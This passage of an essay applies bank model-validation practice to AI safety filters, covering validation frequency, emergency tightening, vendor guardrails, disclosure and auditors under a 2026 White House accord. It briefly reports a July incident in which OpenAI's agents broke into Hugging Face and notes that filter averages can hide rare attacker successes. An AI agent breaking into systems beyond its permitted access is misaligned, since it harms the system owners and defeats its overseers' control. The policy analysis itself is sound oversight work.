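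Monitoring has a similar weakness. A filter's block rate can stay steady while a few attackers get everything they want, because they are such a small part of the traffic. The OCC's framework suggests watching for rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For a biology filter, this means experts should investigate every confirmed miss, even if the averages look fine.

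### How often should a company validate?

Annual validation would be far too infrequent. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic made a significant change to Fable 5 or its filters about every five or six weeks. If a full validation took two months, the report would describe a version that users no longer had.

The company could sort changes by the damage they might do. For a small correction, software could rerun all the test requests in minutes, and the validator would look only at surprising results. A lower recall target, a much higher threshold or a more capable model would need a full review. A new model needs one even if the filter stays the same, because a request the filter misses could now get a more dangerous answer. Retraining the model could also change the scores of a probe, such as Anthropic's, that reads the model's internal activity.

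When to validate a change should also depend on whether it tightens or loosens the filter. SR 26-2 lets a bank use a model before validation when the need is urgent, as long as the bank understands the model's limitations and adds controls such as closer monitoring. Similarly, an AI company that discovers a new attack should tighten its filter at once and validate the change afterwards. Tightening it by mistake will annoy researchers, but the company can undo the change. It should validate before loosening a weapons filter, because it can't take back a dangerous answer.

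An emergency change should expire after a set period, perhaps 30 days, and the old threshold should return unless a validator has approved the new one. Otherwise nobody may check whether the stricter filter is still necessary.

### When somebody else owns the filter

Many businesses use a guardrail they can't inspect. A hospital that builds an app on another company's model may not know the threshold, how the developers trained the filter or when they last changed it. Banks that buy monitoring software often have the same problem. SR 26-2 says that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but that banks should still understand the product and check its results.

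The hospital can do some of this with little effort. For example, it could send the same 500 harmless medical questions to the app every morning. If the filter normally blocks five and one day blocks 15, the provider has probably changed something, and the hospital can ask about it before doctors complain. The hospital shouldn't send dangerous requests without permission, because the provider might ban its account. It therefore has to rely on the provider for evidence about recall.

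The 2011 guidance also recommended that banks plan for the loss of a vendor. The new version doesn't explicitly include this advice, but it is worth keeping for guardrails. An export ban took Fable 5 offline for a time, and a hospital that depended on it would have needed another model with a different filter that the hospital had already tested.

### What AI companies disclose

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and the safety tests it went through. System cards are more open than bank validations, which normally only the bank and its examiners see. But the company chooses what to include, and readers can't check the results against real traffic.

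Outside testing makes up for some of this. Testers can find attacks that the developers missed, and they don't have to defend the filter's design. But they often look for dangerous answers, so they may report little about harmless requests that the filter blocks. Without access to users' requests, they also can't sample the ones that scored just below the threshold.

Anthropic has published more than most about its biology filter, but it apparently hasn't disclosed the current threshold, block rate or recall, or who has to approve a change.

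The threshold can stay secret. The public couldn't interpret a threshold of 0.7 without knowing how the filter scores ordinary requests, and publishing it might help an attacker. Banks keep their thresholds secret too, but examiners can inspect them. The public would learn much more from the block rate, the recall on unseen tests and the date of the last independent review.

### Will the White House accord provide validators?

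On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

They have since agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

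On paper, this resembles the banks' system, because the auditor could provide the independent criticism and the board committee would have the power to act on it. But each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. Banks have a similar conflict of interest when they pay outside validators, but government examiners can check the validators' work afterwards, while the accord assigns nobody to check the auditors' work.

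It is also unclear whether the auditors will look at guardrail thresholds. The White House says the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That describes the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it doesn't obviously include how readily a filter refuses a biologist. The auditors will also monitor "model safety", which could include dangerous requests that a filter misses, but mistaken blocks are hardly a safety problem in the usual sense.

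The companies could settle this in the standards due by the end of January. Each could require its auditor to review the thresholds, the test results and a sample of requests that scored above and below the thresholds, and to report on both harmless requests blocked and harmful requests allowed. The board committee could then ask who approved the last change to the biology filter, and whether that person had also built it.
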